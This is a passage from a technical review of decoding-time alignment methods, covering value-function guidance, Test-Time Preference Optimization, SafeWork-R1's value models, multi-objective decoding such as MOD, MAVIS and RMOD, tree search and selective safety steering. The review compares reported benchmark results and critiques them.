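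Using the trained value function to adjust tokens could make answers much worse. With Tulu guidance, the average score that the reward model UltraRM gave to Mistral 7B's answers fell from 2.05 to −8.01. Liu and colleagues did not calculate a win rate. The Llama 2 models' scores hardly changed. One guess is that the value function was trained mostly on sensible text, so it may score unusual next tokens unreliably, and adjusting every token gives such errors many chances to do harm. Liu and colleagues say in their results that the findings "confirm the theoretical trade-offs" between the two signals, but they list the lack of a theory to explain them as a limitation.

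### The price of adjusting every token

Adjusting tokens takes many more model passes than ranking chunks. For a 300-token answer with chunks of 30, each small model makes 300 successive passes for each line of text, while the value function makes ten. In weak-to-strong search, the small models only process the finished chunks.

When Liu and colleagues timed the methods on Llama 2 70B Chat, token adjustment accounted for most of the extra time. Chunk search alone took only slightly longer than ordinary generation and produced better answers than token adjustment alone. They conclude that chunk search alone may be more efficient in practice. Together with the Mistral results, this is a fairly strong argument against using the full method by default.

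Like emulated fine-tuning, adjusting tokens requires a shared vocabulary and access to the large model's token probabilities. The review and summary experiments therefore used only GPT-2 models, and the four models in the table all use the Llama 2 tokenizer. Liu and colleagues could not have steered Llama 3 or an API model this way, although weak-to-strong search had steered both. Using the trained value function without the token adjustment would remove both requirements, since a value function can score plain text from any model.

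### Training a value function on better answers

Ranking chunks works only as well as the value function behind it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, identify two reasons why trained value functions are inaccurate. Earlier methods typically train on one answer per prompt, which gives a noisy estimate of how an opening will turn out. That answer also comes from the unguided model. Once guidance starts to work, the model writes text of a kind that the value function has rarely seen, and finishes it better than the value function expects. (Zhenhua Liu is the first author here, not Zhixuan Liu.)

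Their method trains the value function in rounds:

1. Sample four answers to each prompt from the frozen model.
2. Score each complete answer with a reward model.
3. Train the value function with the squared loss given above, using the answer's reward as the target at every token.
4. Guide the frozen model with this value function, sample new answers, and train on those.

In step 4, the guided model picks its next token with probability

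$$\pi_V(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t})\; e^{\alpha V_\theta(x,\, y_{\le t+1})}$$

where $\alpha$ is 2 when collecting training data. The program evaluates the value function only on the 20 tokens that the base model considers most likely.

A second round can correct the value function's underestimate of the bold opening. Suppose the large model chooses the bold and plain openings equally often. A plain opening always earns 1, while a bold one leads to the excellent ending, worth 3, one time in five and otherwise earns 0. After the first round, the value function gives the bold opening 0.6 and the plain one 1, so guidance favours the plain one. At $\alpha = 2$, the guided model still starts boldly about 31% of the time, and it then picks the excellent ending 99% of the time. Answers from the second round therefore raise the bold opening's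 estimated value to about 2.97, which reflects what it is worth to a guided model.

A value function of this kind can guide the final answer by adjusting tokens with the formula above or by ranking chunks in a beam search. For token adjustment, Liu and colleagues found that evaluating the value function every two or four tokens worked about as well as evaluating it at every token. Guidance at every token took 2.7 times as long as guidance every four tokens on summaries, and 4.4 times as long on dialogue.

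### Results on summaries, dialogue and instructions

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, always with a value function of about 1 billion parameters:

- Summaries of Reddit posts, written by a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B.
- Multi-turn dialogue from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.
- General instructions, with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

They compared it with three other ways to get a value function. ARGS directly uses the reward model, which was trained to score only complete answers. FUDGE trains on single answers from the base model with the same squared loss. VAS also trains on the base model's answers, but uses temporal-difference learning, in which later estimates help set the targets for earlier ones.

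These are the average rewards when each value function ranked chunks:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| New method, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| New method, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round of training raised the reward by only 0.05 on summaries but by 0.3 on dialogue. A third round on dialogue raised it slightly, to 3.15. More rounds seem to help more when the base model's answers have more room for improvement, as they probably do in open conversation.

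With one round of training, rewards on dialogue also rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt. Four answers gave a clear improvement, and a fifth added little. However, more answers also mean more training data. The experiment did not compare four answers to each prompt with one answer to each of four times as many prompts, so it cannot show that variety within a prompt caused the improvement.

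On dialogue, token adjustment reached a reward of 1.75 at a KL divergence of 0.3 from the base model, while DPO levelled off at 1.65. On general instructions, chunk search with the new value function reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of FUDGE and VAS.

The rewards come from the same model that supplied the training targets, so they mainly measure how well each method maximised that model's scores. As a check, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare dialogue answers with the base model's. Their method won 77.52% of comparisons, DPO 72.45%, VAS 68.49%, IPO (a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting) 66.55% and FUDGE 64.85%. With 300 test conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The lead over FUDGE is clear, while the lead over DPO, which changes the large model itself, is plausible but less certain, even though Liu and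 colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds.

Some published examples show the limits of a small reward model. When a user suggested that sharks do not have many bones, the steered model replied that this is why sharks "can't easily go extinct", which is nonsense. When another user asked how to leave work early while appearing to be there, the base model suggested a VPN. The steered model told the user to follow workplace rules, which is more harmless, but then added several sentences of advice about stress, which the user had not mentioned.

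One value function can guide models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues trained one on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, then used it to steer that model and its 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The average reward rose by 11.5 points for the 1B model, 11.8 for the 3B model and 12.8 for the 8B model. The steered 1B and 3B models each scored higher than the next larger model without steering. All three models belong to the Llama 3 family, so the result does not show that a value function would transfer equally well to models from other families.

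### Guidance against jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the method makes a model safer. They used SALAD-Bench, which contains 5,000 harmful questions rewritten with jailbreak techniques (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). They trained on 4,800 of the questions, tested on the other 200, and used LlamaGuard-2, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

They steered the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct and an "uncensored" version. They tried two value functions on each model, one trained on the standard model's answers and the other on the uncensored model's.

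| Steered model | No guidance | Value function from standard model | Value function from uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama 3 8B | 92.87% safe | 96.14% | 97.48% |
| Uncensored Llama 3 8B | 65.27% safe | 81.04% | 86.17% |

The less safe, uncensored model produced the better value function in both cases. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its answers were more varied. About a third of them were unsafe, compared with only about 7% of the standard model's answers, and so few unsafe answers leave a value function with few examples of what to avoid.

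The improvement is large for the uncensored model, but for the standard model the two value functions differ by about three of the 200 test questions. The training and test questions also came from the same set of attacks, so the results provide little evidence about new kinds of jailbreak. The experiment did not include harmless questions, so a value function that had only learned to favour refusals would have done just as well.

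### What changed in the 2026 version

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, the 2026 ACL version, describes the same algorithm under new names. Iterative Value Function Optimization became Iterative Value Refinement. Sampling several answers, formerly "Monte Carlo Value Estimation", became "Value Exploration", and retraining on guided answers became "Iterative Self-Refinement". The results on the three tasks and on jailbreaks are the same.

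Liu and colleagues still report the 77.52% figure from the GPT-4 comparison, but they now describe it as a supplementary check and base their main conclusions on reward and KL divergence. This makes the conclusions depend more on the reward model that the method was trained to satisfy. One could reasonably argue that the GPT-4 comparison should carry more weight than the reward results, since the GPT-4 judge played no part in the training.

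They also estimated the compute needed for training. For one batch, Iterative Value Refinement needs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, half as many as DPO or IPO but eight times as many as FUDGE or VAS. The factor of eight is expected, because the method uses four answers per prompt and two rounds of training. With this extra compute, its win rate is about 9 points higher than that of VAS. The estimates cover only training, and the value function needs further compute whenever it guides an answer.

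The theoretical argument became more modest. The 2025 paper assumed an equation for the gap between the learned and ideal value functions. The 2026 paper replaced it with an informal explanation, not a proof, of why the method might work. The explanation is based on coverage, which is how well the training answers represent the text an ideal model would write. Several answers per prompt widen the coverage, and guided answers shift it towards high rewards.

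Both versions acknowledge that the method can only choose among continuations that are already fairly likely under the base model. The 2025 version emphasizes that this keeps the text coherent. The later version says explicitly that the method cannot find good answers outside the base model's usual range, and adds that training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Written advice in place of scores

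A value function can show that one continuation is better than another, but it doesn't give the large model a reason it could use. Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) prompts the large model to work out the reason itself.

TPO starts by sampling five complete answers and scoring them with an ordinary reward model. Each round then has four steps:

1. Take the answers with the highest and lowest scores so far. Ask the large model to compare them and explain the strengths of one and the weaknesses of the other.
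2. Ask the model to turn this comparison into specific advice for improving the better answer.
3. Ask the model to write five new answers that follow the advice.
4. Score the new answers and add them to the collection.

After the last round, the program returns the answer with the highest score. Li and colleagues built TPO on TextGrad, a framework that imitates gradient descent in words. They call the comparison a "textual loss" and the advice a "textual gradient", but TPO uses no calculus and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

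In one published example, a user asks for the best universities for studying robotics. The reward model gives four answers scores of −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The lowest-scoring answer names only MIT, and the highest-scoring one lists five universities. The language model notes this difference when it compares the answers, and it suggests adding details such as job placement rates and links with industry. The next answers are longer and cover more universities.

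TPO needs no value function because the reward model scores only complete answers. It also uses only the large model's text output, which avoids the vocabulary problem. It should therefore work with a model behind an API, although Li and colleagues tested only models with public weights.

The method depends on the large model's ability to criticise and revise. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reward fell from round to round. Li and colleagues suggest that small models might need training in giving and following this kind of advice. This reliance on the large model's judgement is almost the reverse of weak-to-strong search, in which small models do all the judging and the large model only continues the text.

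### How much did revision help?

Most experiments used two rounds, because later rounds improved results less than the first. Li and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on example answers but not on preferences (the "SFT" model below). They compared it with a version they trained with DPO, using the same reward model that guided TPO, and with Meta's own Instruct version. They also applied TPO to the Instruct version and to the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small.

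| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| with TPO, 2 rounds | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| with TPO, 5 rounds of 20 answers | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| with TPO, 2 rounds | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
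| Mistral-Small Instruct | 45.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| with TPO, 2 rounds | 53.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, two rounds of TPO raised the SFT model's raw win rate by 24 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 5. Much of the raw gain therefore came from longer answers, which is unsurprising because the advice is often to add detail. Longer answers may also explain part of the gain on Arena-Hard. After correction for length, two rounds of TPO did about as well as DPO training with the same reward model and worse than Meta's Instruct version. TPO beat the Instruct version on the length-controlled measure only with five rounds of 20 answers, or 120 answers per question including the initial 20.

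The results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, are the most persuasive because the judge's preference for detail cannot raise the scores. Scores rose by 4.6 to 9.4 points with two rounds. Choosing the best of several answers, without any written advice, would probably have produced some of this gain.

Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-N, though not on mathematics. With GPT-4 judging a random sample of prompts, two-round TPO with 15 answers beat best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and best-of-60 in 57.5%. This is good evidence that revising drafts can find answers that sampling alone misses. They also tested whether the model needs to see a bad answer as well as a good one. Asking the model to revise its best answer without showing it a rejected one also improved the SFT model, but less than TPO did from the second round onwards. This added little for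 models with preference training.

### Safety results and cost

Li and colleagues measured safety on BeaverTails test questions and 500 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by reporting the average score from a reward model. They also used XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. A classifier called WildGuard judged whether each answer refused or complied, and they reported the share of prompts on which the model correctly refused or complied.

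| Model | BeaverTails reward | Anthropic data reward | XSTest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B DPO | −6.7 | −2.8 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B SFT with TPO, 2 rounds | −4.8 | −0.6 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B SFT with TPO, 5 rounds of 20 answers | −4.1 | 0.4 | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −6.4 | −0.5 | 88.7% |
| with TPO, 2 rounds | −3.6 | 1.3 | 89.6% |
| Mistral-Small Instruct | −5.2 | −0.4 | 87.1% |
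| with TPO, 2 rounds | −3.4 | 1.1 | 90.7% |

The rewards rose sharply, but they are weak evidence of safety. They come from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the same reward model TPO used to select the best and worst answers. It also models general preferences, so a fuller or more polite answer could score higher without being safer.

In one run, Li and colleagues steered the SFT model with a different reward model, from the Tulu 3 project, and scored the answers with FsfairX. The answers scored −4.1 on BeaverTails and 0.1 on Anthropic's data, higher than when FsfairX was used for steering. TPO was therefore not merely exploiting quirks of the model that guided it, but this check is partial because both reward models may give detailed answers higher scores.

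XSTest is the better test of safety, and the gains there were small. Two rounds of TPO improved accuracy by 0.9 points for Instruct, 2.6 for the SFT model (from 87.8%) and 3.6 for Mistral-Small. Moving from two rounds of five answers to five rounds of 20 raised the SFT model's rewards on both datasets but lowered its XSTest accuracy by 0.8 points. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between improvements in refusing dangerous requests and in answering harmless ones. TPO did not harm this balance, which matters because many safety methods cause needless refusals.

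Li and colleagues estimate that two-round TPO takes about 9.3 petaFLOPs ($9.3 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations) per question, compared with 72,840 petaFLOPs for their entire DPO training run. They describe this as less than 0.01% of the training computation, though by their figures it is 0.013%. After about 7,800 questions, TPO has used as much computation as the training run, and from then on the DPO model uses less overall. A busy commercial service would pass that point quickly, but a researcher trying a new reward model on a few hundred questions would use far less computation with TPO.

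A user also has to wait longer. Two rounds involve 15 answers, two comparisons and two pieces of advice, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes. Best-of-15 could generate all its answers at the same time.

### Value models for safety in SafeWork-R1

The laboratory has also used value-guided decoding in one of its own models. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL that accepts text and images. Most of the report covers training, but one component guides the trained model as it generates text.

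This component consists of several "Principled Value Models", each of which scores unfinished answers on one dimension: safety, ethical values or knowledge. The training loss is almost the same as in Integrated Value Guidance:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big(V_k(x,y_{<t};\theta_k) - r_k(x,y)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $r_k$ scores the complete answer on dimension $k$. Dividing by the answer's length stops long answers from dominating the training.

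A small gating module reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each dimension. At every step, the model proposes several continuations, and the program keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of scores:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\; \big(w_{\text{safety}} V_{\text{safety}}(c) + w_{\text{value}} V_{\text{value}}(c) + w_{\text{knowledge}} V_{\text{knowledge}}(c)\big)$$

In the report's illustration, a sensitive question gets a safety weight of 0.8, so the program chooses a refusal as the opening sentence. For a factual question, the gating module can give more weight to knowledge.

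Shanghai AI Lab compared this guidance, using four candidates at each step, with ordinary sampling. It used its own test sets, which contained 1,000 prompts on safety, 2,200 on values and 4,700 on knowledge.

| Measure | Ordinary sampling | With value models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 77.1 | 93.8 |
| Values score | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Knowledge score | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| Knowledge accuracy, checked by rules | 49.2 | 54.3 |

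The first three scores came from judge models that the laboratory trained. Its safety judge matched the human labels on 85.7% of the laboratory's own test examples. Separately, staff who read some of SafeWork-R1's conversations found that the judge sometimes gave low harm scores to answers with harmful content. The 16.7-point improvement in safety is too large to dismiss because of these errors, but its exact size is uncertain.

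Guidance also used more computation in this comparison, since the guided model generated four continuations at each step while ordinary sampling produced one answer. The report acknowledges that the benefit for knowledge is less decisive against best-of-N with the same amount of computation, but it gives no best-of-N scores for any dimension.

According to the laboratory, value models work best on safety because good answers to dangerous requests tend to be similar. Many follow a pattern of refusal that a value model can detect from the first sentence, while good answers to factual questions vary far more. This explanation is convincing, but it also means that a value model could score highly on safety by favouring anything that sounds like a refusal. The evaluation did not test whether the value models made SafeWork-R1 refuse harmless requests more often.

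## How can several objectives be weighed while a model writes, and what have others built?

MODPO builds the preference weights into a model during training. If each objective has its own tuned model, a program can use the same mathematics to apply the weights later, during writing. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). Later methods weigh the objectives with value functions instead. Other groups have changed how the guidance searches for text or how often it intervenes.

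### Multiplying tuned models together

Suppose the tuned model $\pi_i$ is the best model for reward $r_i$, and every objective has the same reference model and the same $\beta$. By the identity behind DPO, $e^{r_i/\beta}$ is then proportional to $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model for the weighted sum multiplies the reference model by $e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}$, so

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i}$$

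MODPO aims to train this model for the same weights. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of log-probability differences, which weak-to-strong search uses as its guiding signal. That search could therefore rank its chunks by several objectives at once, although Zhou and colleagues used only one tuned model at a time.

Because the weights sum to one, the reference model cancels out and the formula reduces to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$. If a larger model replaces the first $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as in emulated fine-tuning, the reference model no longer cancels out.

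In this invented example, a user asks how to get into a locked house. The answer can begin with "Insert" (instructions for picking the lock), "Call" (advice to call a locksmith) or "Sorry" (a refusal). The last two columns give the combined probabilities for two weights on helpfulness.

| First word | Reference model | Helpful model | Harmless model | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
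| "Insert" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| "Call" | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

For "Call", the ratios to the reference model are 0.7 and 1.125. At equal weights, the formula gives $0.4 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 1.125} \approx 0.355$. The other two words get 0.187 and 0.100, and dividing by the total of 0.642 gives "Call" a probability of 0.55.

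"Call" leads at equal weights because both tuned models give it a fair probability, though neither ranks it first. Averaging the two models' probabilities instead would put "Insert" narrowly ahead, at 0.375 to 0.365.

MOD always picks the token with the highest product. In this example, it would write "Call" at helpfulness weights below about 0.71 and "Insert" at weights above that.

### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

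The product formula is exact for complete answers. MOD applies it one token at a time, which can introduce errors because each tuned model's probabilities are based on the rest of the answer serving that model's own objective.

Suppose an opening has two possible endings, one scoring 4 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the other scoring 0 and 4. A second opening always leads to an answer that scores 3 on both. With a weak KL penalty, the first opening's value is nearly 4 under both the helpful model and the harmless model. With equal weights, its combined value is also nearly 4, which beats the second opening's 3. But an answer can have only one ending, and either ending of the first opening has a weighted total of 2.

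Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance. They also prove that imperfect training does limited harm, assuming the mixture is formed over complete answers. If every tuned model's log-probabilities are within $L$ of the ideal ones, the KL-penalised objective falls at most $2e^{C}L$ short of its best value, where $C$ limits how far the tuned and ideal models are from the reference model.

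### MOD compared with MODPO

Shi and colleagues ran MODPO as a baseline for their method, MOD, which most researchers who later proposed alternatives to MODPO did not do. They used Alpaca-7B and 10,000-example BeaverTails datasets for helpfulness and safety, much like MODPO's own safety experiments. MODPO did slightly better but needed a training run for each weighting, while MOD covered every weighting with two tuned models. MOD also generally beat Rewarded Soups, which averages the models' parameters.

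On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with Llama 2 7B, MOD beat Rewarded Soups for every pair of objectives. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of Rewarded Soups. It did worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness with humour. Shi and colleagues could not measure MOD's KL divergence because it picks tokens instead of sampling them, so they printed example answers instead to show that the text stayed reasonable.

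The models only need to share a tokenizer, so they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter programming model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test, against 41.7 for the programming model alone, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With nearly equal weights, toxicity fell to 0.01, but the programming score dropped to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone. Because a mixture can score outside the range of its parts, developers have to test each weighting they intend to offer.

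### MAVIS: one value function per objective

MOD requires a tuned copy of the language model for each objective. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, replace these copies with small value functions built from TinyLlama, and leave the large model frozen. Their method picks the next token with probability

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i V_i(x, y_{\le t})\right)$$

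where $V_i$ is the value function for objective $i$. The program evaluates only the tokens that the large model considers most likely. A user can change the weights for each answer, and adding an objective requires only one more value function.

With perfect training and the same $\beta$, MAVIS and MOD would produce identical token probabilities, because a tuned model's token probabilities already contain the value for its objective. MAVIS therefore shares MOD's problem with openings whose best endings differ by objective. Its advantage is that the added models are smaller.

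Carleton and colleagues train each value function in rounds, on text written with the help of the previous version, much as Liu and colleagues did in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. To get training targets, they branch an answer at random points, complete each branch several times, and average the rewards of the completions. An optional penalty lowers the target for text that strays far from the reference model.

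They tested MAVIS on Anthropic's data with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 100 held-out prompts. Its Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness extended beyond those of MOD and Rewarded Soups, and matched or exceeded that of MORLHF, which they ran only on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model preferred MAVIS when comparing the answers at equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

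| Compared with | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded Soups | 67.5% | 62% |
| MO-ODPO | 35.5% | 62% |

The judge saw each pair in both orders, so these figures have a standard error of roughly 3.5 to 5 points. On the smaller model, MAVIS's lead over MOD could be due to chance, but it clearly lost to MO-ODPO. However, Carleton and colleagues report that MO-ODPO, which puts the weights in the prompt, responded much less reliably to changes in the weights.

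One experiment used Alpaca-7B and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF to compare MAVIS with PARM, a single guiding model that takes the objectives' weights as input. MAVIS earned 36% more reward than PARM when helpfulness was the only objective and 22% more when harmlessness was the only objective. The judge preferred MAVIS's answers only 52% of the time.

The researchers added rounds of training until MAVIS earned higher rewards than the baselines on the test prompts at a similar or lower KL divergence. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took four rounds for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour. Choosing the number of rounds using the test prompts favours MAVIS, which makes the reward results less convincing, and results on fresh prompts might be lower.

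The laboratory's work is only a citation here. Carleton and colleagues list Integrated Value Guidance among their references but do not test it.

### RMOD: protecting the worst-served objective

A user may not know which weights to choose. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, have the algorithm set them. Their method, RMOD, repeats four steps:

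1. Sample 16 continuations of 16 tokens each from the frozen model.
2. Score each continuation with one value function per objective.
3. Find the weights under which even a well-guided model would do worst.
4. Keep the continuation with the highest weighted value under those weights.

For step 3, the program minimises

$$\log\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\lambda \sum_i w_i V_i(x, y'z)\right)\right]$$

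over the weights. Here $y'$ is the text so far, $z$ is a continuation and $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance. The result puts more weight on objectives that are doing badly. At low $\lambda$ the weights stay nearly equal, and at high $\lambda$ most of the weight goes to the worst objective.

In the earlier example of a dangerous question, complying scores 10 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, safe guidance scores 3 and 4, and refusing scores 0 and 5. Complying has the highest total under equal weights. If the three continuations are equally likely, RMOD at $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the helpfulness weight to about 0.30. The totals become 2.3 for complying, 3.7 for safe guidance and 3.5 for refusing, so the program keeps the safe guidance.

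This protection depends on where each reward scale has its zero. If we subtract 5 from every helpfulness score, people's predicted choices stay the same, and so does the best model for any fixed weights. However, helpfulness now looks badly served, so RMOD raises the weight on helpfulness to about 0.53 and selects compliance. Developers therefore need to put the rewards on comparable scales before RMOD can meaningfully identify the worst-served objective.

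Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Anthropic's data with Gemma-2-2b-it. They took the lower of each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and counted a win when it was higher than that of the unguided model's answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons and guidance with equal weights won 57.6%. Models trained on both objectives won 54.6% with reinforcement learning and 52.8% with DPO.

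The gap between RMOD and equal weights is small. If GPT-4o judged all 1,024 prompts from the reward-model evaluation, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. RMOD's advantage was larger when measured by the reward models, but its value functions had learned to predict those models' scores. In a separate test with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights, though both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

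RMOD took 3.28 seconds to write 100 tokens, about ten times as long as ordinary generation. Guidance with fixed weights took 3.14 seconds, so finding the weights added little time. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on RMOD's answers. The resulting model generated text at ordinary speed and won 57.9% of comparisons, so a developer who likes RMOD's balance can train it into a model and avoid most of the extra generation time.

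The laboratory's methods are not among the baselines. Son and colleagues appear to cite MODPO and weak-to-strong search only as background.

### Tree search in place of beam search

Weak-to-strong search permanently discards low-scoring partial answers. W2S-AlignTree, which Ding and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, keeps them in a tree and can return to them. It builds on the laboratory's work by scoring text with the same log-probability difference between a tuned and an untuned small model. The paper also uses that work as a baseline.

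At each step, the program follows the most promising branches down from the prompt, has the large model add several new chunks, and scores them. It chooses a branch $s$ by the highest value of

$$R(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N(s)}\,\big(1 + h\,H(s)\big)$$

$R(s)$ is the best score found so far along the branch, and $P(s)$ is the large model's average probability per token for the chunk. $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ and $h$ are settings. The entropy $H(s)$ measures how evenly the large model spreads its probability over possible continuations, so it is high when the model is uncertain.

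The second part of the formula is a bonus for exploration. Suppose the parent has 16 visits, $P(s)$ is 0.3, $c$ is 1 and $h$ is zero. An unvisited branch then gets a bonus of 1.2, which falls to 0.3 after three visits. The program can therefore return to a branch that looked poor at first once it has explored the others.

When a new chunk scores well, the program passes that score up the tree, and each parent keeps the highest score among its children. The program can use the maximum because it has no opponent and needs only one good answer. Tree search for board games usually averages the scores instead, because an opponent will try to block the best outcome. In Ding and colleagues' tests on summaries with Llama 3 8B, replacing the maximum with an average lowered the reward from 2.18 to 1.46, while removing entropy lowered it only to 2.12.

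On general instructions, tree search scored higher than weak-to-strong search in 12 of 16 comparisons across eight models and two reward models. It scored lower on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct under both reward models. These are the newer instruction-tuned models in the test, so it is unclear whether tree search would help current assistants more than weak-to-strong search, the simpler method.

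Another successor, the Textual Self-attention Network (November 2025), revises Test-Time Preference Optimization, the laboratory's work on written feedback.

### Guiding only some of the tokens

Adjusting every token takes time and may push the text further from the large model's usual output than necessary. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a value function only where the large model is uncertain about the next token, meaning that the entropy of its prediction is above a set threshold. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08. If one has 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would use the value function only in the first case.

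They also tried guiding random tokens, the first tokens of an answer, and tokens chosen by the model's attention patterns, but choosing tokens by entropy worked best. Guiding between 20% and 80% of the tokens gave the best balance of reward and computation. Qwen3 base models could match or beat the fully trained assistant versions with as few as 20% of tokens guided. Combined with best-of-N, the method reached the same quality with a third to a sixth as many passes of the large model.

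An entropy threshold could miss errors to which the model assigns high probability. If a jailbreak makes a harmful opening almost certain, entropy is low and the program doesn't change the opening.

Hu and colleagues also change how the value function learns. The usual loss, which Integrated Value Guidance also uses, compares the estimate at every token with the final reward. They compare only the average of the estimates with the reward:

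$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\right)^2\right]$$

They argue that the usual loss gives every part of an answer the same target and produces nearly uniform estimates, although training on many answers that share an opening should counteract this. But the new loss constrains only the average estimate, so an answer worth 5 could get estimates of 10 in the first half and 0 in the second without any penalty.

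In practice the new loss worked better. On a set of harmful requests, guidance at every token raised Qwen3-1.7B's reward from −6.47 to 12.99 with the usual loss and to 16.25 with the new one. On general instructions, it raised the reward from 1.81 to 3.13 with the usual loss and to 5.53 with the new one. Each task was tested on 100 prompts. The reward model that scored the responses belongs to the same series as the one that supplied the training targets, so it is a less independent check than Hu and colleagues suggest.

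The baselines in this experiment, ARGS and Transfer Q*, came from outside the laboratory. The shared loss, which Hu and colleagues set out to improve, links the experiment to the laboratory's work.

### A limit on needless interventions

Guidance can also damage answers that were already safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits how often this happens. Its value function estimates the probability that an unfinished answer will end up safe. The program samples a token from the large model, accepts it if the estimate is at least a threshold $c$, and otherwise tries another. If every token in a batch fails, it uses the one with the highest estimate. Accepted tokens keep their original relative probabilities, whereas the exponential formula in MAVIS reweights all the candidates.

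With an exact value function $V$, the share of safe answers that the filter would ever interrupt is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the unguided model answers prompt $x$ safely, and the average covers the prompts behind its safe answers. For example, suppose the model answers every prompt safely 90% of the time. The odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 9. To fall below a threshold of 0.5, they must rise past 1 to 1, a ninefold increase. Among answers that end safely, the ratio of the current odds to the starting odds averages 1 at every token. A quantity that is never negative and behaves this way has at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever reaching 9. The filter therefore interrupts at most 11% of safe answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the limit to 4.8%.

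This guarantee doesn't hold for a learned value function, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of safe answers. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of needless interventions, and in the researchers' tests the actual rate stayed close to it.

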